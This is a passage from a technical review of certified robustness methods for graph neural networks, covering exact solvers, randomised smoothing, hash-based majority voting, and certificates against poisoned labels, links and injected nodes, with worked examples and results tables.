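The solver fixes some of the on/off variables, lets the rest take fractional values, and computes a bound. It drops any branch whose bound is positive, because no edit there can change the prediction. Narrower ranges for L and U give better bounds, and Hojny and colleagues narrow them by using the edit budget. Suppose a node's three neighbours contribute at least 2, 1 and −1, and three unlinked nodes would contribute at least −3, −2 and −1. Without the budget, the lowest possible sum includes every negative number, which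 gives −7. With a budget of two edits, the sum starts at 2, and the worst edits add the links worth −3 and −2:

$$2 - 3 - 2 = -3$$

In a branch where the link worth −3 is absent, the bound rises to −2. Hojny and colleagues can also update the ranges this way during the search, but the updates take time and did not make the solver faster overall.

For node classification, they let the attacker delete up to ten links, with at most five per node. Their solver reached an answer for every node, taking an average of 0.10 seconds on Cora and 0.07 on CiteSeer. It found 2,223 of Cora's 2,708 papers robust (82%) and 2,917 of CiteSeer's 3,312 (88%). But they checked each paper against only one other topic, chosen by its position in the list of topics. A full certificate would need to check every other topic, which means six checks per paper on Cora, and would probably lower both percentages.

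Additions are harder because the attacker can link the target to any node in the graph. Hojny and colleagues tested them only on small graphs, where the model assigns one label to the whole graph. The ENZYMES graphs represent proteins and have 33 nodes on average, and the MUTAG graphs represent molecules and have 18. The most connected nodes could have up to s link changes, and the limit fell by one for each link fewer that a node had. Total budgets ranged from 1% to 10% of the links. The solver had two hours per problem:

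| Graphs | s | Solved in two hours | Average time | Proved robust by any solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 2 | 99% | 231 s | 60% |
| ENZYMES | 3 | 85% | 1,533 s | 27% |
| ENZYMES | 4 | 68% | 2,802 s | 10% |
| MUTAG | 2 | 100% | 196 s | 3% |
| MUTAG | 4 | 94% | 1,040 s | 3% |

The times and the shares solved are for SCIP, an open-source solver, with ranges narrowed before the search. Gurobi, a commercial solver, was faster and solved 90% of the hardest ENZYMES problems. With s = 2, the attacker could edit only nodes whose number of links was the highest in the graph or one below it, so even the 60% applies to a weak attacker.

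Whether a certificate is exact also depends on the solver's arithmetic. SCIP and Gurobi sometimes disagreed, partly because a bug made Gurobi report that some problems had no solution when SCIP had found one. Hojny and colleagues left out the inconsistent cases. They note that a claim of robustness relies on the solver's numerical tolerances unless every possible graph is checked.

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* extends this approach to GNNs that take the mean or the maximum over neighbours. Its verifier, GNNev, handles feature changes, link additions and link deletions. It starts with the layer nearest the output and lets the values from earlier layers vary within their bounds. If the rival class can't win within those bounds, the prediction is robust and the verifier can stop. Otherwise, it adds the constraints for the next layer back and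 continues solving, reusing its earlier work.

For the models and deletions that both can handle, GNNev did better than Hojny and colleagues' verifier on node classification and was competitive on graph classification. But allowing any link within a neighbourhood still makes the problem very large. For N nodes and D values per node across all layers, the encoding can need up to 5N²D variables besides the on/off ones. With 100 papers, Cora's 1,433 features, 32 hidden units and seven topics, the maximum is about 74 million. A more recent verifier, RobLight, covers only link changes and uses its own branch-and-bound search. According to the GNNev paper, RobLight, unlike mixed-integer methods, can't produce a proof that another program could check.

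### What no algorithm can verify

Every perturbation set so far fixes the set of nodes and limits the edits. When only links change, there are finitely many graphs to check, so an exact answer is possible in principle. But exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard in general, so some problems will probably always take too long.

Sälzer and Lange proved in 2023 that, if graphs may be of any size, no algorithm can always decide whether a GNN that labels whole graphs will give a specified kind of output for at least one graph. The result requires graphs with enough links per node and sufficiently varied node features. They also proved that an algorithm can decide robustness for GNNs that label individual nodes if the number of links per node is limited. Other researchers, whose work the GNNev paper summarises, studied the problem of checking whether a property holds for every possible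 graph. For certain GNNs with yes-or-no features and capped activations, this problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is believed to be harder than any problem in NP.

### Poisoned training data

All the certificates above apply to a trained model. Under poisoning, a certificate has to cover every model that training on the edited data could produce. For an ordinary neural network, no simple formula links the training data to the final weights.

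*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) gets around this by studying very wide networks. As the layers get wider, a network trained by gradient descent behaves more and more like a kernel machine, which classifies a node by its similarity to the training nodes. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the score of node t is:

$$f(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, K(t, i)$$

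Here y_i is the label of training node i, and α_i is the weight that training gives that node. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on node i would shift the network's output for node t. K depends on the architecture, the links and the features, but not on the labels, so an attacker who changes labels can't alter it.

Suppose three training papers have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 to the target, equal weights, and the labels +1, +1 and −1. The score is 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.1. Changing the first label to −1 makes the score −0.9 + 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.7, which changes the prediction. In the real problem, the weights α also change when the model trains on the altered labels.

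For a kernel machine, a set of conditions identifies the trained weights exactly. The certificate replaces the training process in the attacker's problem with these conditions, and uses on/off variables for the changed labels and the either-or conditions. This produces a mixed-integer linear program whose solution gives the exact worst case. The method can certify one node or many nodes at once, and it works for a broad range of GNNs. The guarantee is exact for the kernel machine, but it applies to a real network only if that network is wide enough to behave like one.

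Researchers first applied this approach to poisoned node features in convolution-based and PageRank-based GNNs. Changing features also changes K, so that version has to allow a range for each similarity and gives a lower bound instead of an exact answer.

Poisoned links have received less attention. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) call certified robustness to poisoning largely underexplored for graphs. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, they certify against changed labels and links together by splitting the training data among many models and combining their predictions by vote. This avoids describing the training process mathematically.

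## Certificates from random noise and from majority votes

Randomised smoothing works for any GNN because it uses only the model's answers. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a graph and returns the most frequent answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_y \Pr\big[f(\phi(x)) = y\big]$$

Here f is the original GNN, φ(x) is a random copy of the graph x, and g is the smoothed classifier. An edit may change f's prediction on some of the copies, but it can shift the vote only by a limited amount, which doesn't depend on how f works. The certificate covers g, so a defender who wants the guarantee has to use g instead of f.

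### How far an edit can shift the vote

*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses the simplest kind of noise. It flips the link between each pair of nodes with the same probability, adding the link if it is absent and deleting it if it is present.

Suppose that probability is 0.2, the top class wins 90% of the noisy copies, and the attacker adds one link. The noisy copies then differ only in how often they contain that link:

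| The attacked pair in a noisy copy | Copies of the original graph | Copies of the edited graph |
|---|---|---|
| Not linked | 80% | 20% |
| Linked | 20% | 80% |

The proof has to hold for any GNN with a 90% share, so it assumes the least favourable one. That GNN picks the top class on all the copies without the link, since the edit makes those copies rarer. They account for 80 of its 90 points, and the other 10 come from half of the copies with the link. On the edited graph, its share would be:

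$$20\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 80\% = 60\%$$

The top class keeps its majority, so one edit can't change the prediction. The same calculation for two edits gives only 30%, so the proof covers only one edit. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, guarantees that no other GNN whose top class starts with a 90% share would fall below these figures.

Wang and colleagues prove that, with this noise, nobody can certify more edits without assuming something about the GNN. The certificate has to hold even for the least favourable GNN, which may be very different from the real one, so failing to certify a prediction doesn't show that an attacker could change it. Bojchevski and colleagues call this a limitation of smoothing, because it ignores useful facts about real GNNs, for example that they often give linked nodes the same prediction.

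The calculation is fast because only the edited pairs matter. For r edits, Bojchevski and colleagues sort all possible copies into r + 1 groups by how many of the r pairs the noise has flipped, so the number of groups does not depend on the size of the graph. An earlier method used far more groups. On a set of photographs, it took four days to compute guarantees that their method matched in 2.5 milliseconds.

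### Where statistical confidence enters

There are too many possible noisy copies to classify them all, so the top class's share must be estimated from a sample. Bojchevski and colleagues use 1,000 copies to find the top class and a million to estimate its share. They then replace the observed share with a lower confidence bound that exceeds the true share at most 1% of the time. The resulting certificate can therefore be wrong, with a known probability, unlike one from an exact solver.

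The 1% risk applies to each node separately. If a defender certifies 1,000 papers this way, an average of up to ten certificates could rest on a share that is too high. The defender can lower this risk, but then needs more copies to certify the same number of edits.

Small samples also limit what a unanimous vote can prove. Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*, used 200 copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. Their formula divides the allowed error among the classes, so if all n copies agree and there are C classes, the lower bound is:

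$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{C}\right)^{1/n} = \left(\frac{0.001}{7}\right)^{1/200} \approx 0.957$$

For Cora's seven topics, even 200 votes out of 200 therefore count as only 95.7%.

### Why equal flipping ruins a sparse graph

Cora-ML has 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, but almost four million pairs of papers. If the noise flips 1% of all pairs, it deletes about 80 real links and adds about 39,400 false ones. Each paper then has about 28 false links and fewer than six real ones, so the GNN mostly averages over unrelated papers.

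Weaker noise would damage the graph less but certify almost no edits. At a noise rate of 1%, the top class needs more than 99.5% of the votes to certify even one edit. A rate of 20% would lower that threshold to 87.5% but give each paper more than 500 false links.

Lin and colleagues tested equal flipping on Cora and PubMed. They tried nine flipping rates and kept the one that worked best on clean graphs, but the smoothed model was still much less accurate than the ordinary one before any attack.

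Wang and colleagues did get certificates on Cora with equal flipping. Their certified accuracy, the share of papers that a model classifies correctly and whose labels provably won't change, was 55% for up to five edits, 50% for up to ten and 49% for up to fifteen. If the attacker can change only the target's own links, their method can add noise to those links alone.

Still, link edits can't affect a model that ignores links. In a different experiment, with 30% of the papers labelled, an MLP that used only the words scored 67.8% on Cora. A certificate against link edits is useful only if it guarantees higher accuracy than such a model achieves, and these figures are probably too low.

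### Separate rates for adding and deleting

Bojchevski and colleagues solve this by using two rates. The noise adds each missing link or word with a small probability p₊ and deletes each existing one with a larger probability p₋. In one experiment on Cora-ML's links, they set p₊ to 0.00002 and p₋ to 0.4. Those rates delete about 3,200 of the 7,981 links and add about 80.

The same problem affects words. A paper in Cora-ML contains about 51 of the 2,879 words in the vocabulary. Flipping 10% of the entries would delete five of its words and add about 283 others. With p₊ at 0.01 and p₋ at 0.6, the noise deletes about 30 words and adds 28, so the paper has about as many words as before.

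For each node, Bojchevski and colleagues computed the largest number of word changes anywhere in the graph that they could certify a GCN against, and averaged this number over all nodes. The method in the second row hides a random 80% of the entries instead of flipping them.

| Noise | Words deleted | Words added |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flipping, 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Hiding 80% of entries | 2.01 | 2.01 |
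| Add 1%, delete 60% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| Add 1%, delete 80% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| Add none, delete 80% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Separate rates raised the certified number of deletions about fivefold or more. They helped less with additions, especially when the noise made no additions. Accuracy on clean data varied by at most two percentage points across the rates compared for word changes.

The certified ratio, meaning the share of nodes with a certificate at a given number of edits, was lower for links than for words, and lowest for added links. Bojchevski and colleagues attributed this to most papers having few links. The ranking of models also reversed between word and link changes. A graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, had the highest certified ratio for word changes, while APPNP, which spreads predictions by personalised PageRank, had the highest for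 link changes. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the models was really robust, particularly to link changes.

The noise rates used for links help explain why added links are so hard to certify against. If the noise deletes an added link in only 40% of the copies, the other 60% still contain it, and the proof has to allow for the GNN misclassifying all of those. The top class then needs more than 99.998% of the votes for the prediction to be certified against one added link.

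### Noise that only deletes links

Removing an attacker's link from most copies takes much heavier deletion. Suppose the noise adds nothing and deletes each link with probability 0.9, and the top class wins 95% of the copies. If the attacker adds r links, the noise deletes all of them in 0.9^r of the copies. Those copies look exactly like copies of the original graph, so the top class still wins 95% of them. Its overall share is therefore at least:

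$$0.95 \times 0.9^{\,r}$$

After six added links, this is 0.505, so the prediction stands. After seven it is 0.454, and the proof fails.

The same noise can certify many more deletions. If the attacker deletes r links, a noisy copy of the edited graph looks like a copy of the original in which the noise happened to delete the same links. That is true of 0.9^r of the original's copies. In the worst case, all the losing votes, 5% of the total, fall among them, which leaves the top class with a share of at least:

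$$1 - \frac{0.05}{0.9^{\,r}}$$

This stays above one half for up to 21 deletions. Bojchevski and colleagues also found that deletion-only noise greatly improved certificates against deleted links. Like Zügner and Günnemann, they consider these certificates useful for graphs where an attacker may already have added links.

The drawback is that the GNN receives only a tenth of the links in each copy. The next table shows how this loss grows. Its second column gives the maximum number of added links that deletion-only noise can certify against when the proof requires a majority, even if all the copies' votes agree.

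| Links deleted by the noise | Most added links certified | Copies in which a paper with four links has none left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 6% |
| 80% | 3 | 41% |
| 90% | 6 | 66% |
| 99% | 68 | 96% |

Lin and colleagues used deletion-only noise with GNNs trained by contrastive learning, which needs no labels and teaches the model to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same node. On the citation graph with 169,343 papers, they reached a certified accuracy of 44.0% against up to ten added links. By the formula above, certifying ten additions requires the noise to delete more than 93% of the links.

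When their noise deleted 99.9% of the links, certified accuracy hardly changed with the number of added links, as one would expect from a model that almost never sees a link. High certified accuracy at such deletion rates is mainly evidence that the words in the papers are informative.

But deleting links doesn't always make a model less accurate. On PubMed, Lin and colleagues' smoothed and ordinary models both scored 79.5% before an attack. After PR-BCD changed 10% of the links, the smoothed model scored 78.8% and the ordinary one 73.2%. Lin and colleagues had trained the smoothed model on graphs with missing links, so it had learned to handle the noise. Bojchevski and colleagues also trained on noisy inputs, which consistently raised the number of nodes they could certify.

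### Noise on randomly chosen nodes

Some attackers control only a few nodes, such as hijacked accounts, but can change a lot about each. To certify robustness against them, ordinary smoothing would need to add heavy noise to every node, even though nearly all of them are clean.

In hierarchical smoothing, Scholten and colleagues choose each node with probability p and add noise only to the chosen nodes. The other nodes keep their exact features, which helps accuracy. They also attach a marker to every node showing whether it received noise.

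If the attacker has edited r nodes, the noise covers all of them in p^r of the copies. In the rest, at least one edited node is in plain view. The proof assumes the worst about those copies, counting them all as votes for the top class before the attack and against it afterwards. For the remaining copies, it uses an ordinary smoothing certificate, which needs to consider only the edited nodes. If the top class had a share s before the attack, its share afterwards is at least:

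$$p^r \cdot \rho\!\left(\frac{s - (1 - p^r)}{p^r}\right)$$

The function ρ gives the ordinary certificate's lower bound for a given starting share. On Cora-ML, one of the best values of p was 0.81. With a share of 95% and one edited node, the starting share for the ordinary certificate is 0.76/0.81, or 93.8%. The lower bound must then be at least 61.8%, because 81% of that is just over half.

This also limits the number of attacker-controlled nodes that a vote can certify against. With p at 0.81, the noise covers three edited nodes at once in 53% of copies but four in only 43%, so no vote can certify against an attacker who controls four. Raising p raises the limit but adds noise to more of the graph.

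Scholten and colleagues compared hierarchical smoothing with two alternatives on Cora-ML, including a test where the attacker could delete up to 40 words from one paper. Adding noise to every paper kept accuracy fairly high but gave weak certificates. Hiding all the words of randomly chosen papers gave strong certificates but lowered accuracy. Hierarchical smoothing gave better combinations of accuracy and certificate strength than either alternative, particularly when the attacker controlled few papers but could change many words in each. They tested it only for changes to features, although the method could in principle also use noise on links.

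### Splitting a graph by a hash

Voting can also give certificates without random noise. The defender splits the data into parts so that one edit can reach only one part, gets a prediction from each part, and counts the votes. An edit can at most turn one vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction is safe against r edits if:

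$$r \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Here t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. With 40 votes against 25, the prediction tolerates seven edits, which leave at worst 33 votes against 32, but an eighth could reverse the result. The defender counts every vote, so the guarantee involves no sampling or confidence level.

The defender should split the data so that each link's part doesn't depend on the other links. They can do this by hashing the names of a link's two endpoints and using the result to pick a part. A hash function turns a string of characters into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same string. If the defender instead sorted the links alphabetically and assigned them to parts in turn, one added link would shift every link after it into a different part, and the attacker could affect every vote with a single edit.

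*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses majority voting to protect models that assign one label to a whole graph against edits at test time. It divides the graph's links among several subgraphs, applies the same trained GNN to each, and returns the most common answer. To protect against changed features, it divides the nodes among the subgraphs instead. On eight datasets, GNNCert did better than three earlier methods.

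The later paper *AGNNCert* (2025) aims to extend GNNCert's guarantee to arbitrary changes. It points out that GNNCert doesn't classify individual nodes and can't handle attackers who add nodes, and it describes GNNCert's guarantee as covering changes to links or to features, but not both.

Each subgraph keeps only a fraction of the original links, as does a noisy copy when most links are deleted. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) builds its subgraphs from both the original graph and the complete graph, in which every pair of nodes is linked. It applies the vote to explanations as well as predictions, and guarantees that the explanation for a prediction stays close to the original when an attacker changes a limited number of links.

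### Voting against poisoned training data

Under poisoning, each part needs its own model, trained only on that part. Training has to be deterministic, so that a model whose part hasn't changed always gives the same answer. With k parts, the vote can tolerate at most k/2 edits, so a strong guarantee requires many parts.

This works well for images. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so splitting them into 1,000 parts still leaves 50 images in each. Researchers used this split to reach a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 changed labels.

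*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) applies the same idea to graphs with PGNNCert. It hashes the training graphs into sets of subgraphs, trains a classifier on each set, and splits a test graph the same way before the vote. But when Gosch and colleagues ran PGNNCert with 60 parts in 2026, its certified accuracy against changed links was below the accuracy of an MLP, which ignores links, on every dataset they tried.

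Gosch and colleagues attribute the failure to how little data each part contains. If 40% of Cora-ML's papers have labels, each of the 281 parts gets about four labels. There are seven topics, so the average part lacks examples of at least three. Even the best possible guarantee from 281 parts would cover only 140 changed labels.

Accuracy falls well before that point. When 30% of the papers are labeled, each of 80 parts gets about ten labels. A vote among 80 GCNs was right about 40% of the time, compared with 78.8% for one GCN trained on all the labels. With 100 parts, accuracy was just over 20%.

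Splitting the links causes a similar problem. With 50 parts, each has about 160 of Cora-ML's 7,981 links, spread among 2,810 papers, so most papers have no links in any given part. Each GCN then has little information besides the papers' words. Beyond about 30 parts, the vote was less accurate than an MLP.

### Inventing labels and links

Gosch and colleagues' remedy, called ST-GPA, fills each part with labels or links that its own model invents. For labels, it has five steps:

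1. Hash each labelled paper's words to decide which part gets its label. Every part keeps the whole graph and all the words.
2. Within each part, run label propagation from the few available labels. For each topic, add the 50 highest-scoring papers as if they had real labels.
3. Train a GNN on the enlarged set, and add the 50 papers per topic that it is most confident about.
4. Train the part's final GNN on all these labels.
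5. Let the final GNNs vote.

The invented labels don't weaken the proof, because each one stays in the part that produced it. A poisoned label may lead to many wrong labels within its part, but together they can change at most one vote.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because a GNN can learn little from ten labels, while label propagation needs no training and can use the links immediately. On Cora-ML, 50 to 200 invented labels per topic worked well, ten were too few, and 600 or more included too many mistakes.

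For links, each part keeps all the labels but only its share of the links. ST-GPA trains a first GNN on this sparse graph, then links the pairs of papers that the GNN most confidently assigns to the same topic. This usually adds more links than the original graph had, up to 20 times as many in most of the experiments. ST-GPA then trains a second GNN on the expanded graph and uses its prediction as the part's vote.

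These repairs restored accuracy on clean data to about 80% when Gosch and colleagues split the labels and about 76% when they split the links. The guarantees can cover up to 40 changed labels with 80 parts and up to 400 changed links with 800 parts, though fewer papers have a certificate as the number of edits rises. Replacing one link with another counts as two edits.

For changed labels, Gosch and colleagues also compared ST-GPA with the exact certificate based on kernels, using a version of Cora-ML with only two classes. The exact method becomes too slow with more than a small number of labels, so the test was small. These are the certified accuracies, with the variation between runs:

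| Labels changed | ST-GPA | Exact kernel certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5% ± 17.8 | 68.7% ± 6.8 |
| 10% | 36.2% ± 1.4 | 32.6% ± 2.0 |

ST-GPA did about as well, which is encouraging because splitting so few labels should put it at a disadvantage. It also applies to ordinary GNNs, whereas the kernel method is exact only for infinitely wide ones, and it works on the graph with 169,343 papers.

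The guarantee against changed links is harder to interpret. With 800 parts, each part has only about ten of Cora-ML's real links, so the first GNN must generate nearly all the links that the final GNN uses, mostly from the papers' words and labels. The model therefore resists link edits largely because it makes little use of the real links, much like smoothing with heavy deletion.

Gosch and colleagues report that they can keep strengthening this guarantee by adding parts. This makes sense because with more parts than links, many parts would have no real links, and an attacker's edits could reach only a few parts. An accuracy of 76% is still higher than that of the MLPs in the same study, which scored between 68% and 74% on the four citation graphs, but those MLPs had no invented labels or links to learn from. Comparing ST-GPA with an MLP trained on invented labels would show how much the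 real links contribute.

Protecting labels and links together is harder because each part then has few labels and few links. On PubMed, which has 19,717 papers, Gosch and colleagues could use 250 parts and still get useful certificates. On the smaller citation graphs, they could use only about ten, and the vote guaranteed almost nothing against even one edit. The repairs still raised accuracy on clean data by 15 to 20 points on these smaller graphs.

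The method also has three limitations. First, it requires that the attacker cannot change the papers' words, because the hash uses them to assign labels and links to parts. Rewriting one paper could move its label and all its links to other parts, affecting many votes at once. Second, the graph must be homophilous, since both repairs rely on linked papers sharing a topic. On artificial graphs, ST-GPA began to help when about 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. Third, inventing links takes a lot of computing time on large graphs. On the graph with 169,343 papers, one part took 68 seconds even when the number of invented links only matched the number of real ones, so 800 parts would take about 15 hours on the same equipment.

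Nobody knows how much more robust these votes are than the certificates prove. Gosch and colleagues attacked the 800-part version with edits designed to fool a single GCN, and accuracy hardly changed. But the attack didn't account for the splitting, and they know of no established way to compute gradients through hundreds of separately trained models.

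## Which edits should a certificate cover?

Most certificates for graphs cover every graph within an edit budget, including graphs that no attacker would produce. Gosch and colleagues' 2026 certificate against poisoning still works this way. Supporters of this approach consider it the safe choice because a proof for the whole budget also covers every realistic edit within it.

Critics object to budgets for two reasons. A node can't be certified if the budget allows even one harmful edit, including one that nobody could make, so fewer nodes are certified than could be. A budget can also allow edits that change the correct label, and the certificate then guarantees a wrong answer.

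*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* covers the widest range of edits. The attacker may add and delete nodes and links and rewrite features, in any combination. However, the method can count a single change as many edits. In the version that splits a graph by its links, adding a paper with 20 links counts as 20 edits, and rewriting a paper's words counts as one edit for every link the paper has. *AGNNCert*, which covers edits at test time, certifies some node classification predictions against up to 200 edits.

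### A node with two links and a budget of three

The artificial graphs from Gosch and colleagues' work on over-robustness allow a test of the second objection, because the most likely class is known after every edit. One example is a node with two links, both to its own class, and features at the mean for that class. Each harmful edit lowers the log-odds of the node's own class by 1.44. K is again the distance between the two classes' average features.

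| Harmful edits | Log-odds at K = 1.5 | Log-odds at K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 3.1 |

At K = 1.5, the third edit makes the other class more likely. If a model classifies this node correctly and has a certificate for three edits, the certificate proves that the model is over-robust. Graphs where the more likely class changes are also common within the budget. About half of the other nodes belong to the other class, so three random new links all lead there about one time in eight. A model that ignores links gets this certificate for every node, even though the best possible classifier could not get it here.

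At K = 3, the features are informative enough that the model should keep its answer, so the objection depends on the data. It also depends on what "correct" means. If the attacker forged the links and the node's real class has not changed, the defender wants a certificate for three edits.

A certificate for three edits also covers two, so anyone who distrusts the third edit can ignore it. This is a good defense of budgets for a single prediction, but not when researchers rank or train models by the largest budget they can certify, because that rewards models for ignoring links. Limiting the attacker to as many edits as the node has links would solve the problem in this example, because two edits leave the log-odds at 1.1.

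### Certificates against injected nodes

The simplest way to cover nodes that an outsider adds is to put some unconnected nodes in the graph beforehand and certify against any links the attacker gives them. If the attacker gives ten of these nodes five links each, the noise has to delete all 50 links in more than half of the copies. Noise that deletes each link with probability 0.9 does this in only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of copies.

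Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, add a second kind of noise. It picks nodes at random and removes all their links at once, so it can disconnect an injected node in one step. If the noise deletes links with probability p_e and disconnects nodes with probability p_n, the chance that it cuts off all ρ injected nodes, each with up to τ links, is:

$$\tilde p = \Big(p_n + (1-p_n)\,(p_e + p_n - p_e p_n)^{\tau}\Big)^{\rho}$$

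The first term covers an injected node that the noise disconnects directly. The second covers one that loses each of its links separately, either because the noise deletes the link or because it disconnects the node at the other end. With both probabilities at 0.9, ten nodes with five links each lose all their links in 95% of copies. If the top class has a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, the prediction is safe when:

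$$\tilde p\,(p_A - p_B + 1) > 1$$

On Cora-ML, this method reached a certified accuracy of 72.9%, compared with 0% for the simple fix, against ten such injected nodes with any features. Allowing ten links per node lowered the method's certified accuracy only to 72.1%.

Accuracy before any attack was lower, at 73.5% compared with 80.9% for the simple fix. A real link remains only if the noise neither deletes it nor disconnects either of its endpoints. By the formula, any pair of rates that can certify ten nodes with five links each deletes more than 98% of the real links. Deleting 99% of links without disconnecting any nodes would also pass the threshold, since 0.99⁵⁰ is 61%, so the baseline probably scored zero because of the rates that Lai and colleagues tried. They left out settings less accurate than a model that ignores links.

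For poisoning, Lai and colleagues train a new model on each noisy graph. In one version, a model doesn't vote on a node that the noise has left without links. The attacker can then change how often a node gets a vote by giving it more links, so the proof needs a limit on how many links a node can gain. They assume that no node gains more links than it already had, the limit that worked in the two-link example. This version certified 55% of nodes on Cora-ML and 43% on CiteSeer against ten injected nodes.

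Even a certificate designed for a realistic attacker may greatly understate robustness. When an actual attack added 50 nodes to Cora-ML, the model was right 76.2% of the time, but its certified accuracy was only 2.1%. Lai and colleagues also tested a film recommender, where fake accounts are a familiar problem. With no fake users, 20.9% of its recommendations were right. With three, each rating up to ten films, only 8.1% were guaranteed to be right, compared with 5.6% under an earlier method.

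The voting method in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* later gave stronger guarantees against poisoning by injected nodes. The version that splits the graph by its nodes doesn't limit how many links each injected node has.

### One edited graph, many targets

An attacker can produce only one edited graph, so separate certificates for each node understate how much of the graph is safe. In *Collective Robustness Certificates*, Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) instead ask how many predictions one edited graph could change.

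They start with an ordinary certificate for each node n and find p_n, the smallest number of edits it doesn't cover. A two-layer GNN uses only information from nodes within two links of n, so only edits there count against n. For changes to words, the attacker's problem is:

$$\max \sum_n t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m \in F(n)} b_m \ge p_n t_n, \qquad \sum_m b_m \le r$$

Here b_m is the number of edits at node m, F(n) is the set of nodes within two links of n, r is the total budget, and t_n is 1 if the edits in F(n) exceed what n's certificate covers. Suppose ten papers lie in separate parts of the graph, and each has a certificate for six word changes. With a budget of 20, an attacker could exceed any one of these certificates, so no single prediction is guaranteed. But exceeding each certificate takes at least seven changes, so the attacker can do this for at most two papers,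 and at least eight predictions stay the same.

On CiteSeer, this raised the average certified number of word deletions from 7 to 351. The deletions are spread over a graph of 2,110 papers, and the average gives more weight to budgets at which more predictions are safe, so the figure doesn't mean that a typical paper withstands 351 deletions near it. The result is also only a count of safe predictions and doesn't identify them. A count may be enough for a platform that classifies thousands of accounts, but it is of little use to someone worried about one account.

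Schuchardt and colleagues' method can add realistic limits even when the original certificates don't have them. On Cora-ML, with a total budget of 1,000 deleted links, allowing only one deletion per node more than doubled the share of safe predictions. The method can also cap the number of nodes the attacker controls. With that cap, raising the total budget makes no difference beyond some point, because a few controlled nodes can affect only a limited number of others.

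This method fails against added links, because an attacker who can link any two nodes can bring any node within two links of any target. Added links are the main threat from outsiders, though Schuchardt and colleagues call them less relevant in practice.

Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, solved this for injected nodes by counting the paths from those nodes to each target. They assume that a copy's vote changes whenever at least one path survives the noise. For a two-layer GNN, the chance of this is at most:

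$$1 - (1-q)^{a}\,(1-q^2)^{b}, \qquad q = (1-p_e)(1-p_n)$$

Here a is the number of direct links from injected nodes to the target, and b is the number of two-step paths. The target is safe if this chance is less than half the gap between the top two classes' vote shares. A linear program bounds how many targets the attacker can reach with the available links. It allows fractional links, which can only overstate the damage.

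For example, let p_e be 0.9 and p_n be 0.8, so that q is 0.02. If the vote is 95% to 5%, an attacker using only direct links needs 30 of them to break one target's guarantee. On CiteSeer, 140 injected nodes with four links each have 560 links, enough for 18 such targets. The published results for 100 correctly classified targets are close to this estimate:

| Injected nodes | Safe, certified one at a time | Safe, certified together |
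|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 86.2% |
| 140 | 0% | 81.2% |

The one-at-a-time certificate fails abruptly because, at these noise rates, its formula can't cover more than 44 injected nodes even if the vote is unanimous. It does better than the collective certificate against small attacks, where the fractional links make the collective bound slightly too pessimistic. Both certificates use the same noisy copies, so a defender can compute both and use the better one.

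### Symmetries and unequal costs

Some changes provably leave the answer the same. For example, the order in which a computer lists a graph's nodes is arbitrary, so renumbering them changes the adjacency matrix but not the graph. In the five-paper graph, with citations a–b, b–c and d–e, suppose papers c and e swap names. The citations become a–b, b–e and c–d, which looks like two deletions and two additions. If the papers' words are swapped along with their names, the graph is unchanged. If the words are not swapped, the same four changes are the attack that linked a neural-networks paper to a genetics paper.

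*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* builds this into the distance between two inputs:

$$\hat d(x, x') = \min_{g}\ d(x,\, g \cdot x')$$

The minimum is over all changes g known to preserve the meaning, such as renumberings. For graphs, this gives the graph edit distance, which is the number of links someone must add or delete to make two graphs identical apart from the numbering. Deciding whether this distance is below a given limit is NP-hard. But a GNN gives each node the same prediction however the nodes are numbered, and the paper proves that an ordinary certificate for such a model already covers every renumbered version of the graphs it covers. Existing certificates for GNNs therefore cover far more matrices than previously claimed.

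This gives a precise meaning to "the same graph", but it doesn't make the set of edits more realistic, since renumbering isn't a threat to a GNN. The paper's second extension, which gives each kind of edit its own cost, is more useful for that:

$$c_1\,(\text{words added}) + c_2\,(\text{words deleted}) + c_3\,(\text{links added}) + c_4\,(\text{links deleted}) \le \epsilon$$

Earlier certificates gave each type of edit a cost of either 1 or infinity, and an infinite cost forbids the edit. With other costs, such as 1 for adding a link and 5 for deleting one, an attacker with a budget ε of 5 can add five links or delete one. In a test on Cora-ML with a smoothed GCN, raising the cost of additions greatly increased certified accuracy, while the cost of deletions hardly mattered. The paper suggests that adding links changes predictions more effectively than deleting them. But the smoothing noise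 deleted 80% of links and added only 0.1% of the missing ones, and noise of that kind gives weaker guarantees against additions regardless of the model. An experiment with word changes is better evidence, because its certificate used no noise and the cost of additions still mattered more.

### Degrees, homophily and readable text

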